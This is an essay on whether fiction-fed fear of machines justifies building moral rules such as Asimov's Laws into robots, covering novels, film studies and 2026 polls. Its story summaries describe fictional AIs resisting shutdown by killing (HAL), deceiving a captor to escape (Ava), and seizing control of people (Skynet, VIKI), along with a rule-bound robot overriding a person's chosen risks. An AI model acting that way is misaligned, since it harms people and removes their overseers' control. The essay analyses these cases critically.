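# Fiction and public fear of machines as a motive for building moral constraints into robots

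## The Frankenstein complex and the case for moral machines

The Frankenstein complex is Isaac Asimov's name for the unreasoning fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers. Asimov (1920–1992), an American biochemist and science fiction writer, thought that stories had fed this fear and that engineers could answer it by building robots that could not hurt people. His Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in a 1942 story, are the most famous list of rules for such robots. Writers, philosophers and roboticists have repeated versions of his reasoning ever since, arguing that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have made people afraid of machines, and that machines therefore need built-in moral rules that put human beings first.

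The reasoning mixes a claim about how stories affect people with a claim about what good engineering requires, though either could be true without the other. Separating them requires some familiarity with the stories, several of which differ from what most people remember.

### The creature and the revolt

Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* in 1818. Victor Frankenstein, who has studied alchemy and then modern science, discovers how to create life and makes a man. When the creature opens its eyes, Victor is appalled and runs away, and he does not see it again for two years. The creature survives alone and learns to speak and read, but its appearance horrifies people. It has killed Victor's young brother by the time it confronts him, but it comes to bargain for a companion of its own kind. Victor agrees and begins making one. Then it occurs to him that the second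 creature might be less compliant than the first, and that the two might have children, so he destroys her while the first creature watches. In revenge, it kills his closest friend and his bride. Victor dies pursuing it, and the creature leaves to end its own life.

An essay on technophobia from Aberystwyth University traces the violence in this plot to Victor's neglect. The creature "begins life as a gentle soul", in the words of the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster*, and rejection makes it monstrous. Hollywood's film versions added a demented assistant, a criminal brain and a random rampage, and made the creature a menace from the start, most famously in Boris Karloff's 1931 portrayal.

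The change matters to anyone who wants an engineering lesson from the story. If the creature is bad because of a bad part, the remedy is to build it better, with some restraint inside. But if it goes bad because its maker abandoned it, the remedy is a maker who stays, and it is hard to see what rule inside the creature would have worked instead. Victor does try making a companion, which the Aberystwyth essay calls a "technical fix", and it makes everything worse. So the films give more support than the novel to a person who cites Frankenstein as a reason for putting moral rules into machines. The dread is older than the films, though. Shelley herself wrote that any human attempt to mock "the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world" would have a supremely frightful effect.

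A century later, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek extended the theme from a single creature to factory-made workers in *R.U.R.* (1921), short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*. The play made the word "robot" famous. It comes from the Czech *robota*, which Bear, in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, translates roughly as "unwilling worker". As Clarke (1993) summarizes the plot in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Rossum finds a biological method of making artificial people and mass-produces them as servants, and they rebel, become the dominant race and wipe out humanity. These robots are flesh rather than metal, but the metal robots of later fiction inherited their role as servants and their rebellion.

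*R.U.R.* is the model of the takeover story, in which machines escape human control and kill, rule or replace people. *Frankenstein* does not quite fit that model, because Victor's creature is alone and ruins one household. The rival species exists only in Victor's imagination, when he destroys the creature's companion.

### Asimov's answer

Asimov began reading science fiction as a boy, when magazines were full of robots that destroyed their makers. In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), quoted on a University of Michigan page about his books, he recalled that he "quickly grew tired of this dull hundred-times-told tale" and resented its "purely faustian" picture of science. (Faust is the scholar of legend who sells his soul for knowledge.) He blamed the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum. His own robots, in a phrase that Clarke quotes, would be "machines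 designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

Asimov's complaint was about a plot. He was a young writer looking for something new to do with robots, and the Laws served him well. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac*, they helped to end the worn-out convention of the robot as metal monster and gave him a long run of stories about loopholes. Public fear figures more plainly in his later accounts. In 1981, in a passage that the Aberystwyth essay reproduces, he wrote that his stories had "self-consciously combated" the Frankenstein complex and made robots into "the servants, friends and allies of humanity". Both motives may well have been real, but he inferred what the public thought from the magazines it read.

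Asimov was also not the first to write a likeable robot. In January 1939 the magazine *Amazing Stories* published "I, Robot" by Eando Binder, the joint pen name of the brothers Earl and Otto Binder. Its hero, Adam Link, is a well-meaning machine whom people persecute. In Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), the roboticist Robin Murphy recounts how Adam finds a copy of Shelley's novel and finally understands why everyone treats him so badly. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the story an "anti-Frankensteinian parable", and its entry on the Frankenstein monster calls Asimov's picture of himself as a pioneer "a trifle disingenuous". Asimov had read and admired Binder. He began his first robot story within months, and his publisher later used Binder's title for Asimov's first collection, against his wishes.

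What Asimov added was the rules. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* gives them as they stood in "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow" one to come to harm.
2. It "must obey orders given it by human beings", unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. It "must protect its own existence", so far as the first two Laws permit.

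Each Law gives way to the ones above it, so a robot will destroy itself on command but disobey a command to kill. Asimov credited the wording to John W. Campbell Jr, the editor of *Astounding*, and to a conversation they had in December 1940. Campbell disagreed, saying the Laws were already implicit in the stories Asimov had brought him.

Asimov introduced the term "Frankenstein complex" in "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947), five years after the Laws. In the line that introduces it, quoted in Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex*, a character concedes that the complex "has a certain justification—hence the First Law in the first place". Elsewhere Asimov called it "the unreasoning human fear of robots". These descriptions are hard to reconcile because they give the First Law different purposes. If the fear is unreasoning, the Law serves to reassure nervous customers, but if the fear is partly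 justified, the Law protects people, and robots would need it even if nobody were nervous. Much later writing on moral machines shifts between these two views in the same way.

Murphy distinguishes the Frankenstein complex from the uncanny valley. The Frankenstein complex is the belief that intelligent robots will rise up against their creators, whatever the robots look like. The uncanny valley, an idea from robotics, is the creepiness of a machine that looks or moves almost, but not quite, like a living thing.

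### A knife with a hilt

Asimov's best argument for the Laws rests on ordinary engineering practice rather than fear. It appears in the same 1964 introduction, and the Aberystwyth essay quotes it at length. He granted that knowledge has its dangers, but argued that retreating from it would mean giving up what makes people human. People already build safeguards into dangerous things, such as hilts on knives, banisters on stairs, insulation on electric wiring and safety valves on pressure cookers. He considered a robot "simply another artifact", no more a trespass on God's territory than a pressure cooker, and expected its designers to attend to its dangers as designers always have. On this view, anyone who expects a robot to turn on its maker must assume that engineers will leave out the kind of safeguards they build into everything else.

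This argument answers the Faust plot well, but it doesn't fully support the Three Laws, because a hilt is nothing like the First Law.

A knife's hilt keeps the user's hand off the blade. It does not stop the user from stabbing a neighbour, and nobody thinks the knife is defective for that reason. The First Law requires far more. Clarke points out that it bars a robot from injuring a person even when instructed to, and so rules out the robot's use as a tool or accomplice in murder. Unlike a hilt, a robot that obeys the First Law also has to understand its situation. It must identify the people around it, predict how its actions will affect them and decide what counts as harm. Most of Asimov's plots depend on a robot getting one of these wrong.

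A safety limit is an engineering bound on speed, force, distance or operation that works without moral reasoning by the machine. For example, a factory arm with a safety limit stops when its sensors register contact. It does so for both a worker's shoulder and a cardboard box, and does not need to tell them apart. A moral constraint is a rule in a machine's decision-making that forbids or requires actions on moral grounds. A household robot applies one when it refuses its owner's order to push a visitor down the stairs. To refuse, it has to classify the visitor as a person, predict the fall and rank the order below the rule against injury.

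Either device might prevent a broken neck, but they fail in different ways. The arm fails when a sensor breaks or when the engineers set the force threshold too high, and an inspector with a gauge can find both faults. The household robot can misjudge a situation even when its sensors are perfect. It might mistake a rescue for an assault, or believe an owner who lies about what is at the bottom of the stairs.

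Asimov's comparison therefore supports safety limits directly, but it supports moral constraints only where no safety limit is enough. Anderson and Anderson, in their edited collection *Machine Ethics*, give a reason to think such cases exist. The benefit of an autonomous machine is that it can take over a task from people. They lose that benefit if they have to supervise its every move, so they would like to trust it to make correct ethical decisions by itself. On this view, the need for moral constraints grows with the freedom that people give the machine. An arm bolted to a factory floor has almost no freedom, while a robot that looks after an old man in his flat, and has to decide whether to call his daughter when he tells it not to, has a good deal.

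An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes or applies moral judgements itself. A humanity-centred moral code is a set of moral constraints whose highest priority is protecting human beings. The Three Laws are the plainest example of such a code, since the ban on harming people overrides everything else in them.

### The films that people cite

Asimov tried to put an end to stories about machines taking over, but they persisted. People today repeatedly cite the same two films to explain why the public fears machines.

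In *The Terminator* (1984), directed by James Cameron, a military computer network has decided that all humans are a threat and has started a nuclear war to destroy them. Its machines are losing to the survivors, so it sends a cyborg assassin back from 2029 to Los Angeles in 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, whose unborn son will lead the resistance. A soldier from the future dies protecting her, and she crushes the cyborg in a hydraulic press.

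In *The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, a programmer known as Neo learns that his world is a computer simulation. Machines that won a war against humanity keep people in pods as a source of energy and feed the simulation to their minds. Neo joins a band of rebels, learns to break the simulation's rules and defeats the programs that police it.

Both descend from *R.U.R.* rather than from Shelley. The machines act together, they want humanity dead or subdued, and nothing like the First Law restrains them. A viewer might understandably think that the missing piece was a moral code. The plots would also fail if the military had kept a person in charge of its missiles, which is a more ordinary safety measure.

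### The acceptance argument and the distortion claim

The acceptance argument is that robots need moral constraints because a fearful public will otherwise reject them. On this view, robots could do a great deal of good, but people will be too afraid to allow them into their homes, hospitals and streets as long as they expect robots to turn on human beings. Moral constraints that people can see and understand would remove that expectation, so anyone who wants the good that robots could do should want the constraints.

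In an e-mail to colleagues that he later published on the University of Memphis' *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, the robotics researcher Lee McCauley described "a general fear of intelligent robots" among the public, fueled by the media and above all Hollywood. He described the Three Laws as a means of calming human fears and keeping robots in check, then asked whether anyone could implement them. Anderson and Anderson start from a similar premise, that nobody would feel comfortable with autonomous machines that lack ethical safeguards.

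The acceptance argument is easy to confuse with the simpler argument that robots need moral constraints to keep them from hurting people. The simpler argument depends on facts about robots, while the acceptance argument depends on facts about the public. A harmless robot might need a visible moral code before anyone would buy it, and the acceptance argument would give no reason to constrain a dangerous robot that everybody adored. A further problem is that if the aim is acceptance, a convincing label saying "this robot obeys the Three Laws" works as well as actual constraints, at least until the first accident.

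The opposing view, the distortion claim, is that this same fear drawn from fiction pulls design or policy away from the harms that matter most. Someone who pictures a robot army will ask for rules against revolt, when the actual harm may be a worker injured because of a badly placed sensor or a patient whose robot sends recordings of her bedroom to its manufacturer. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer raised a version of the worry about rules in *Robot Ethics* (2007), an editorial in *Science*. He suspected that all attempts to govern complex robots with coded rules might be misguided, and remarked that governments were drafting their own versions of Asimov's laws regardless.

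### Three links

Both positions are part of a longer argument that stories cause fear of machines, that this fear leads designers and lawmakers to demand constraints, and that the constraints either improve or distort what people build. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as proof of another.

Films alone cannot establish that stories cause fear of machines, because they show what their makers thought would sell. Surveys can show whether people are afraid, and whether those who watch more takeover stories are more afraid. But it is hard to tell from surveys whether the films cause the fear, since nervous people may seek out such films or avoid them. Experiments give better evidence of cause, because researchers can assign people at random to watch a takeover story or something else and compare their answers afterwards.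 Even so, an effect that lasts an hour does not establish a lifelong fear. Murphy reports that whether people have a Frankenstein complex at all is endlessly debated. She also notes that researchers have built a questionnaire to measure it, and takes this to show that they believe it is real. They may, but measuring how much people fear robots does not show whether films caused the fear.

They might, for instance, be afraid for their jobs. An Associated Press report, *From Isaac Asimov to Aimee Mann, 'robophobia' plagues humans* (2017), describes the difficulties of Howie Choset, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who was then promoting robots in American manufacturing. The fear that made his work harder was the fear that robots would take people's work. No takeover story is necessary to explain that one. And the First Law would not obviously help with it, because a robot can put a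 welder out of a job without laying a finger on him. (Whether unemployment counts as "harm" under the First Law is the sort of question on which Asimov could have hung a story. Clarke, for his part, lists job displacement among the indirect harms that robots can do.)

The example also shows that the acceptance argument does not depend on the first link, while the distortion claim does. If people are afraid enough to refuse robots, their fear is a problem for the robot maker whatever its source, although the source will affect which remedy works. The distortion claim is specifically about fear drawn from fiction, so it would not apply to fear that came from factory closures.

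The natural evidence for the second link, from fear to constraints, is what designers and lawmakers say and write in papers, interviews, the preambles of laws and committee minutes. McCauley's e-mail, for example, shows that at least one researcher offered public fear as a reason to consider the Three Laws, but not that any engineer changed a robot as a result. People give reasons that will appeal to their audience. A manufacturer that would have fitted a contact sensor anyway, to avoid lawsuits, may still mention *The Terminator* in its press release. Better evidence would be a constraint that appeared after a scare and that no accident, lawsuit or safety standard can explain.

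Fiction has also shaped robotics through delight, an influence that people who look only for fear will miss. Clarke reports that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager.

The third link concerns results, which can't be established from anyone's fears or motives. Whether people adopted a rule out of panic or after sober thought doesn't settle whether it saves lives. The relevant evidence is how robots with moral constraints behave in tests, compared with robots that have only safety limits, and how the harms that a law addresses compare with the harms in the accident records. Defenders of the acceptance argument have to show that the constraints make robots safer, or at least that they lead people to take up useful robots they would otherwise have refused. Defenders of the distortion claim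 have to name the neglected harm and show that attention to revolt caused the neglect. That is hard to show, because a public scare about killer robots might just as easily bring new money and new inspectors to the whole field, including those who check the sensors.

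## What novels and films show about machines and their rules

If stories make people afraid of machines, there must be many frightening stories, and we can at least check that by looking at the novels and films that writers and studios have offered audiences. These works also bear on the proposed remedy of building moral constraints into robots. In many of them, trouble arises even though the machines have a moral code. People who cite *The Terminator* in favour of moral constraints tend to assume that the trouble in such stories comes from machines that lack one.

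### Nine films of revolt

Korać (2024), in *Why Do We Fear The Robopocalypse?*, searched nine films for the ideas that make viewers afraid of intelligent machines. The word "robopocalypse" comes from *Robopocalypse*, a 2011 bestseller by the robotics engineer Daniel H. Wilson about an uprising of networked robots. The oldest of the films is *The Invisible Boy* (1957) and the newest is *Ex Machina* (2015). *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, and three more date from the 1970s: *Westworld* (1973), its sequel *Futureworld* (1976) and *Demon Seed* (1977). The other three are *Blade Runner* (1982), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999).

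Korać chose the nine films because they tell dystopian stories about people and robots, reached a large public, influenced later science fiction films, and have ideas and visual design that give viewers something to think about. The last reason can't have counted for much with *The Invisible Boy*, which he describes as a naively plotted fantasy for young fans. He calls five of the films "thin", meaning that action takes the place of any serious thought about how people and robots might live together. The five include *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, the two films that people cite most.

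He finds four recurrent ideas. The first is that humanity will become redundant once machines surpass it. The second is that machines will pursue their goals without regard to good or evil. The third is that machines will abuse people emotionally. In *Ex Machina*, the captive robot Ava lets a young programmer believe that she loves him so that he will help her escape, then leaves him locked in the house. The fourth is that people will lose control of their own minds and bodies. The supercomputer in *The Invisible Boy* has radio capsules put into the brains of scientists and soldiers, and the one in *Demon Seed* imprisons its inventor's wife and forces her to bear its child.

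A humanity-centred moral code would address some of these fears better than others. It directly answers the fear of moral indifference but does little about redundancy, since a machine can outdo people at everything without injuring anyone. Emotional abuse comes under the First Law only if hurt feelings count as harm. Asimov explored that reading in "Liar!" (1941), in which a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear and makes them much unhappier. A machine instructed to keep people safe above all else might control their minds and bodies by building something like the simulation in *The Matrix*, which Korać notes keeps its captives docile and happy.

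Korać reduces the four ideas to one, the fear that machines will refuse to recognise us as human beings. He takes "recognition" from the philosopher Axel Honneth, for whom it means affirming that another person has the same worth as oneself. Korać argues that people already exploit and discard each other and fear that machines will treat them the same way. Like Asimov, he wavers over whether the fear of machines is irrational, calling it so at the start and suggesting at the end that it may not be.

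This is a useful account of the nine films, but it can't show that films in general are like them, because the sample is small and Korać picked only dystopian ones. A University of Cambridge team studying how films portray AI scientists started with more than 1,400 films and kept the 142 most influential from 1920 to 2020. Measuring how often machines in films are hostile would require a sample that also includes films with friendly ones.

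### Counting friends and enemies

Several people have done so, and hostile machines do not dominate their counts.

Chris Noessel, who writes about interfaces in science fiction, rated 327 AI characters from film and television for Sci-fi interfaces' *Gendered AI* series (2019). On his five-step scale, the robot Wall·E is very good, Iron Man's assistant JARVIS is somewhat good, and Skynet, the military network in the Terminator films, is very evil. A character who has to obey somebody else can rank no worse than somewhat evil, whatever it does. Noessel found a roughly even split between good, neutral and evil characters, with slightly more evil than good. He calls the scoring "wholly subjective", so that small difference doesn't mean much.

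In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) identified 108 distinct robots in 134 films rated above 5 on the Internet Movie Database. Of the 59 that work as servants or assistants, 49 (83 per cent) are considerably loyal to their owners, which is far from the robot revolt in *R.U.R.* But this figure overstates the loyalty of robots as a whole, because the study puts soldiers, including the shape-shifting killer of *Terminator 2*, in a separate category. The results also depend on how robots are counted. Six of the 108 come from the Terminator films, and a different researcher might have counted them as a single threat.

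In *Robots in movies*, Oliveira and Yadollahi (2024) analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots. The robots tended to be either extremely sociable or violently destructive, and the sociable ones were slightly more common. Relations between people and robots were therefore mostly friendly or antagonistic, and rarely indifferent.

These studies disagree about which side is ahead, but the differences are small, and the samples vary more than the results. Noessel counted characters from television as well as film. Saffari and colleagues took about a third of their films from the five years before the study and fewer than 6 per cent from before 1980, and they regret having no Japanese animation. Oliveira and Yadollahi looked only for social robots, which presumably favours sociable characters.

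None of the three covers novels. Noessel left literature out of his survey, although he remarks in Sci-fi interfaces' *Gendered AI initial results* (2019) that it is much freer than screen fiction to experiment with ideas. The largest collection that includes books, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), has 13,058 moments from 783 works, but it labels the machines' decisions and does not sort the machines into friends and enemies.

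Whether a fictional AI is an individual or a system also matters for moral constraints, and a count of good and evil machines misses this difference. In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used text-analysis software on the plot summaries of 113 films and identified four portrayals of AI: an individual or a system, each either for or against humanity. Victor Frankenstein's creature, if it counted as an AI, would be an individual against humanity, while Skynet is a system against it. A rule built into a robot is a plausible remedy for one bad robot, but it is less clear what such a rule would do about a system that runs a country's missiles.

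Films show a wider variety of AIs than public discussion suggests. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, compares two findings. Osawa and colleagues identified 115 AIs in films and sorted them into humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers and infrastructure. Chubb and colleagues consulted experts and concluded that the range of stories about AI is narrow, with the machine as threat most prominent. Pintér suggests that either the experts overlook the variety or the media keep picking the same few examples. The second explanation fits the habit of citing two films out of hundreds. It would also mean that a count of films is a poor guide to the stories people have in mind, since it gives *The Terminator* the same weight as a film that hardly anyone saw.

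### Speedy and the selenium

Asimov's "Runaround", the first story to give the Three Laws in full, is about a robot that gets stuck because of them. The philosopher Tom Sorell retells it in Robohub's *Asimov’s laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017). Two men on Mercury send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some selenium. A toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy the robot, so it retreats. As the danger fades, it feels obliged to go back, and it ends up going round in circles.

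The Second Law (obey) outranks the Third (protect yourself), so Speedy should walk into the gas. But Asimov imagines the Laws as forces of varying strength inside the robot's brain. One of the men gave the order casually, so its force is weak, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its self-protection because it is expensive.

Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the selenium with a constant strength of 2, while the danger pushes it away with a strength of 20/*d*, where *d* is its distance from the selenium in metres. The push grows as Speedy gets closer. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, since Asimov gives no such formula.

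At 20 metres the push away from the selenium is 20/20 = 1, which is weaker than the pull of the order, so Speedy walks in. At 5 metres the push is 20/5 = 4, which is stronger than the pull, so Speedy backs away. At 10 metres the push is 20/10 = 2, the two forces cancel, and Speedy moves neither in nor out. The balance fixes only Speedy's distance and is the same at every point 10 metres from the selenium, so Speedy circles it.

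If the man had given the order twice as firmly, with a strength of 4, the forces would balance where 20/*d* = 4, so Speedy would get closer but still stall at 5 metres. In general, it stalls at a distance of 20 divided by the strength of the order. Doubling the strength halves the distance, but no order is strong enough to bring it to zero.

The men get out of this by using the First Law. In Sorell's retelling, they put themselves in harm's way and tell Speedy that they will die if it does not get the selenium. Fetching it now prevents harm to human beings, which is a far stronger pull than any errand. If that pull has a strength of 1,000 in the invented scheme, Speedy stalls 2 centimetres from its goal, well within reach of its arm. If the First Law overrides the others completely, the push away from the selenium no longer counts and Speedy does not stall.

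The story partly vindicates the First Law, since nobody dies and the top rule does exactly what Asimov wanted it to do. But the rules also caused the trouble. Speedy has no fault in its wiring and no wish to rebel, and the order was sensible. A ranked list of rules in English doesn't settle how a machine should combine them, so whoever builds the robot has to choose. A robot that follows the ranking strictly will destroy itself over a trivial errand, while one that weighs the rules against each other will avoid that but can get stuck halfway.

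The rescue depends on the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Sorell objects to this half in particular. He imagines a robot that helps an elderly person live independently. The person wants to take a steep walk and accepts the risk of a fall, as a competent adult may. The law that saved the men on Mercury would require the robot to stop the walk. Sorell grants that fears about robots hurting people have some basis, but he thinks preventing harm is too narrow an aim, since people may reasonably choose some harm for the sake of running their own lives.

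### Half of the First Law

In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", the story that introduced the Frankenstein complex, people at a research station on an asteroid sometimes work in low radiation that is safe for a short time. Robots keep rushing in to save them, and the radiation ruins the robots' brains almost at once. So the station orders some robots with only the first half of the First Law. These robots may not injure a human being, but they have no duty to prevent an injury.

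The robot psychologist Susan Calvin finds a flaw in this repair, which looks sensible and is close to what Sorell's elderly walker needs. A robot with the shortened law could kill a man without breaking it. The robot could hold a heavy weight above him and let go, knowing that it is quick enough to catch the weight before it lands. Once the weight is falling, catching it is a matter of preventing harm, which the shortened law no longer requires, so the robot could let the weight hit him.

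The plot starts when an irritated researcher tells one of the modified robots to get lost. It obeys by hiding in a room with 62 others that look just like it. Calvin eventually tricks it into giving itself away. The robot then tries to attack her, and her colleagues destroy it.

The company cannot ask for help, because the public would be outraged to learn that such a robot exists. As in the acceptance argument, people in the story tolerate robots because they believe in the First Law, and the company keeps their trust after quietly changing the Law for its own convenience.

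### HAL and VIKI

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spacecraft in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, also has conflicting instructions. When HAL reports a fault that nobody else can find, the astronauts secretly agree to disconnect it. HAL reads their lips, kills all but one of the crew and refuses further orders. It tells the survivor, "This mission is too important to me to allow you to jeopardize it", as Korać transcribes the line.

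Korać traces the killings in *2001* to HAL's orders. HAL's function is to give the crew accurate information, but ground control has told it to hide the mission's true purpose from them. It cannot do both while the crew is alive. If they are dead, there is nobody to lie to. Saffari and colleagues instead cite the film as a case of a machine that kills to survive. The crew was about to switch HAL off, which supports their reading.

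On Korać's reading, HAL is in Speedy's position without Speedy's First Law. Both machines have conflicting instructions. Speedy never resolves the conflict, but it does no harm because hurting the men is never an option for it. HAL tries to resolve it by killing the crew, and has no rule ranking their lives above the mission to prevent this. That makes *2001* a stronger case for the First Law than *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, whose machines also lack such a code but are at war with humanity from the outset, whereas HAL is only trying to do its job. Ground control could also have avoided the conflict by telling the astronauts where they were going.

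The film *I, Robot* (2004) uses Asimov's title and Laws, and its villain believes she is obeying them. VIKI, a central computer that controls a city's new household robots, observes that humans fight wars, poison their planet and otherwise endanger themselves. Because her highest duty is to protect them, she concludes that robots must take charge, confine people to their homes and accept the deaths of some who resist.

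The First Law bans robots both from injuring people and from allowing harm through inaction, and these two demands can conflict. To use invented figures again, a robot curfew might kill 100 people who fought it but prevent 10,000 deaths from crime and war. Imposing the curfew would break the first ban, and not imposing it would break the second. The law doesn't specify which ban takes priority when every option harms somebody. VIKI gives priority to the second, compares the number of deaths, and imposes a dictatorship.

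The idea also appears in Asimov's later novels, which add a "Zeroth Law" that ranks above the First and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, to allow humanity to come to harm. It permits a robot to injure individuals for the good of the species. The first robot to act on it, in *Robots and Empire* (1985), cannot be certain that its choice will turn out well for humanity, and the uncertainty destroys its brain. Another robot later admits that an injury to a person can be judged, but that humanity is an abstraction. VIKI is dangerous because she does not share these robots' doubts about judging what is good for humanity.

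VIKI is an awkward case for anyone who wants a humanity-centred moral code, because her own code puts protecting human beings first. Removing the duty to prevent harm and keeping only the ban on causing it would block her reasoning, but that is the shortened law of "Little Lost Robot", under which a robot could drop a weight above a person and then choose not to catch it.

### Two opposite lessons

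People can accurately cite novels and films to show either that machines need moral rules or that such rules fail. Examples of the need for rules include Skynet, the machines of *The Matrix* and HAL, while examples of their failure include Speedy's circling, the hidden robot and VIKI. "Runaround" can support either argument, because the rules cause Speedy to stall and later make him rescue Powell.

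Neither set of stories is strong evidence about real machines, because writers need something to go wrong. If the robots have no rules, that absence can cause the trouble, but if they have rules, the trouble has to come from a loophole, as it does in many of Asimov's stories. How often rules fail in fiction therefore reflects what makes a good plot, and engineers can't use it to estimate how often real rules would fail. The loopholes can still be real flaws, however. The falling weight would reveal a gap in the shortened law even if Asimov had described it in a technical memo.

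Other stories fit neither lesson, because rules have little to do with whether their machines are safe. In *The Invisible Boy*, a robot that has befriended the child shuts down the murderous supercomputer. The giant in *The Iron Giant* (1999), as Saffari and colleagues note, learns loyalty by making friends with people. In *Autómata* (2014), another of Korać's examples, a robot alters itself in defiance of its built-in protocol and then saves the life of the man investigating it. Similarly, Sonny in *I, Robot* can disregard the Three Laws and helps defeat the computer that claims to follow them. These plots are closer to Shelley's novel, where the outcome depends on how people treat the creature, than to Asimov's view of rules as a safety feature, like the hilt on a knife.

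These findings come from close reading and viewing, which cannot establish what audiences take away. Korać assumes that stories of robot revolt help to produce the public's fear of technology, but he could not have tested this by analysing his nine films. The relationship may be less simple, since Riek, Adams and Robinson, in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, surveyed 287 people and found that those who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. In focus groups that Pintér describes, people discussing new technologies often brought up science fiction ironically or as a joke. Researchers would need to ask viewers of *I, Robot* whether they came away thinking that robots need better laws, that robots should have none, or nothing about laws at all.

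## What surveys and interviews find about fear of machines

The acceptance argument starts from the premise that the public is afraid of machines, and there is now plenty of evidence of such fear in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 11 per cent were not concerned at all.

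Pollsters now mostly ask about AI rather than robots. Their results are still partly relevant to fear of robots, because many people picture a robot when they hear "artificial intelligence". Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI, and 554 mentioned robots. But someone who worries about AI may be thinking of a chatbot, which has no body and so doesn't need a moral constraint against using physical force on people.

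### Fear of what?

In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to the Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. It would be a mistake to read Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, from around the same time, as the share of Americans who expect machines to revolt.

Much of the 40-point gap probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI could *potentially* threaten human survival. People can have that concern without thinking the threat is likely, just as homeowners can worry about fire without expecting their house to burn down. A "high risk" is a much stronger claim. A third of the country still saw a high risk of extinction, which is a lot of people, but the other dangers in that poll ranked well above it. Seventy-three per cent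 saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 per cent that it would increase economic inequality.

Americans are also more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News surveyed 2,051 adults in mid-September for *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

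People more often fear that a robot will follow its maker's harmful orders than that it will revolt, which makes it hard to equate the public's fear with the Frankenstein complex. The First Law would help with both dangers, so a person could want a robot that refuses to hurt people without getting the idea from *The Terminator*.

In three polls, about 70 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce jobs or worried that it would, though the questions differed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years and 5 per cent expected more. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac surveyed by telephone in March expected AI to reduce job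 opportunities. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 71 per cent of 4,446 adults surveyed in August 2025 were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". An even larger share of that sample, 77 per cent, worried that someone would use AI to stir up political chaos.

Worry about jobs may also affect people's other views of AI. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways too, while age and party made little difference. This is only an association, and it may arise because some people are pessimistic about everything. But it fits the trouble Howie Choset had promoting factory robots.

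An interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, shows how hard it is to sort these fears by source. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he mentioned *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. But his number one concern about AI was losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. A researcher counting mentions of takeover stories would have attributed his fear to film.

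### When the worry rose

Fear that came from fiction ought to rise and fall with fiction, or at least stay fairly level while the famous films stay the same. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited went like this:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
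|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Unlike later versions, the 2021 question opened with a description of AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew had dropped this description by December 2022, when concern was still at 38 per cent, so the change of wording can't explain the jump.

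Nearly the whole rise took place in the eight months after that. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and millions of people were talking to a fluent machine for the first time. *The Terminator* was 38 years old by then and *The Matrix* was 23, so such films alone can't explain why people became worried in the spring of 2023. They could still have contributed by giving people a ready-made idea of where a fluent machine leads, but a poll about feelings would not show that.

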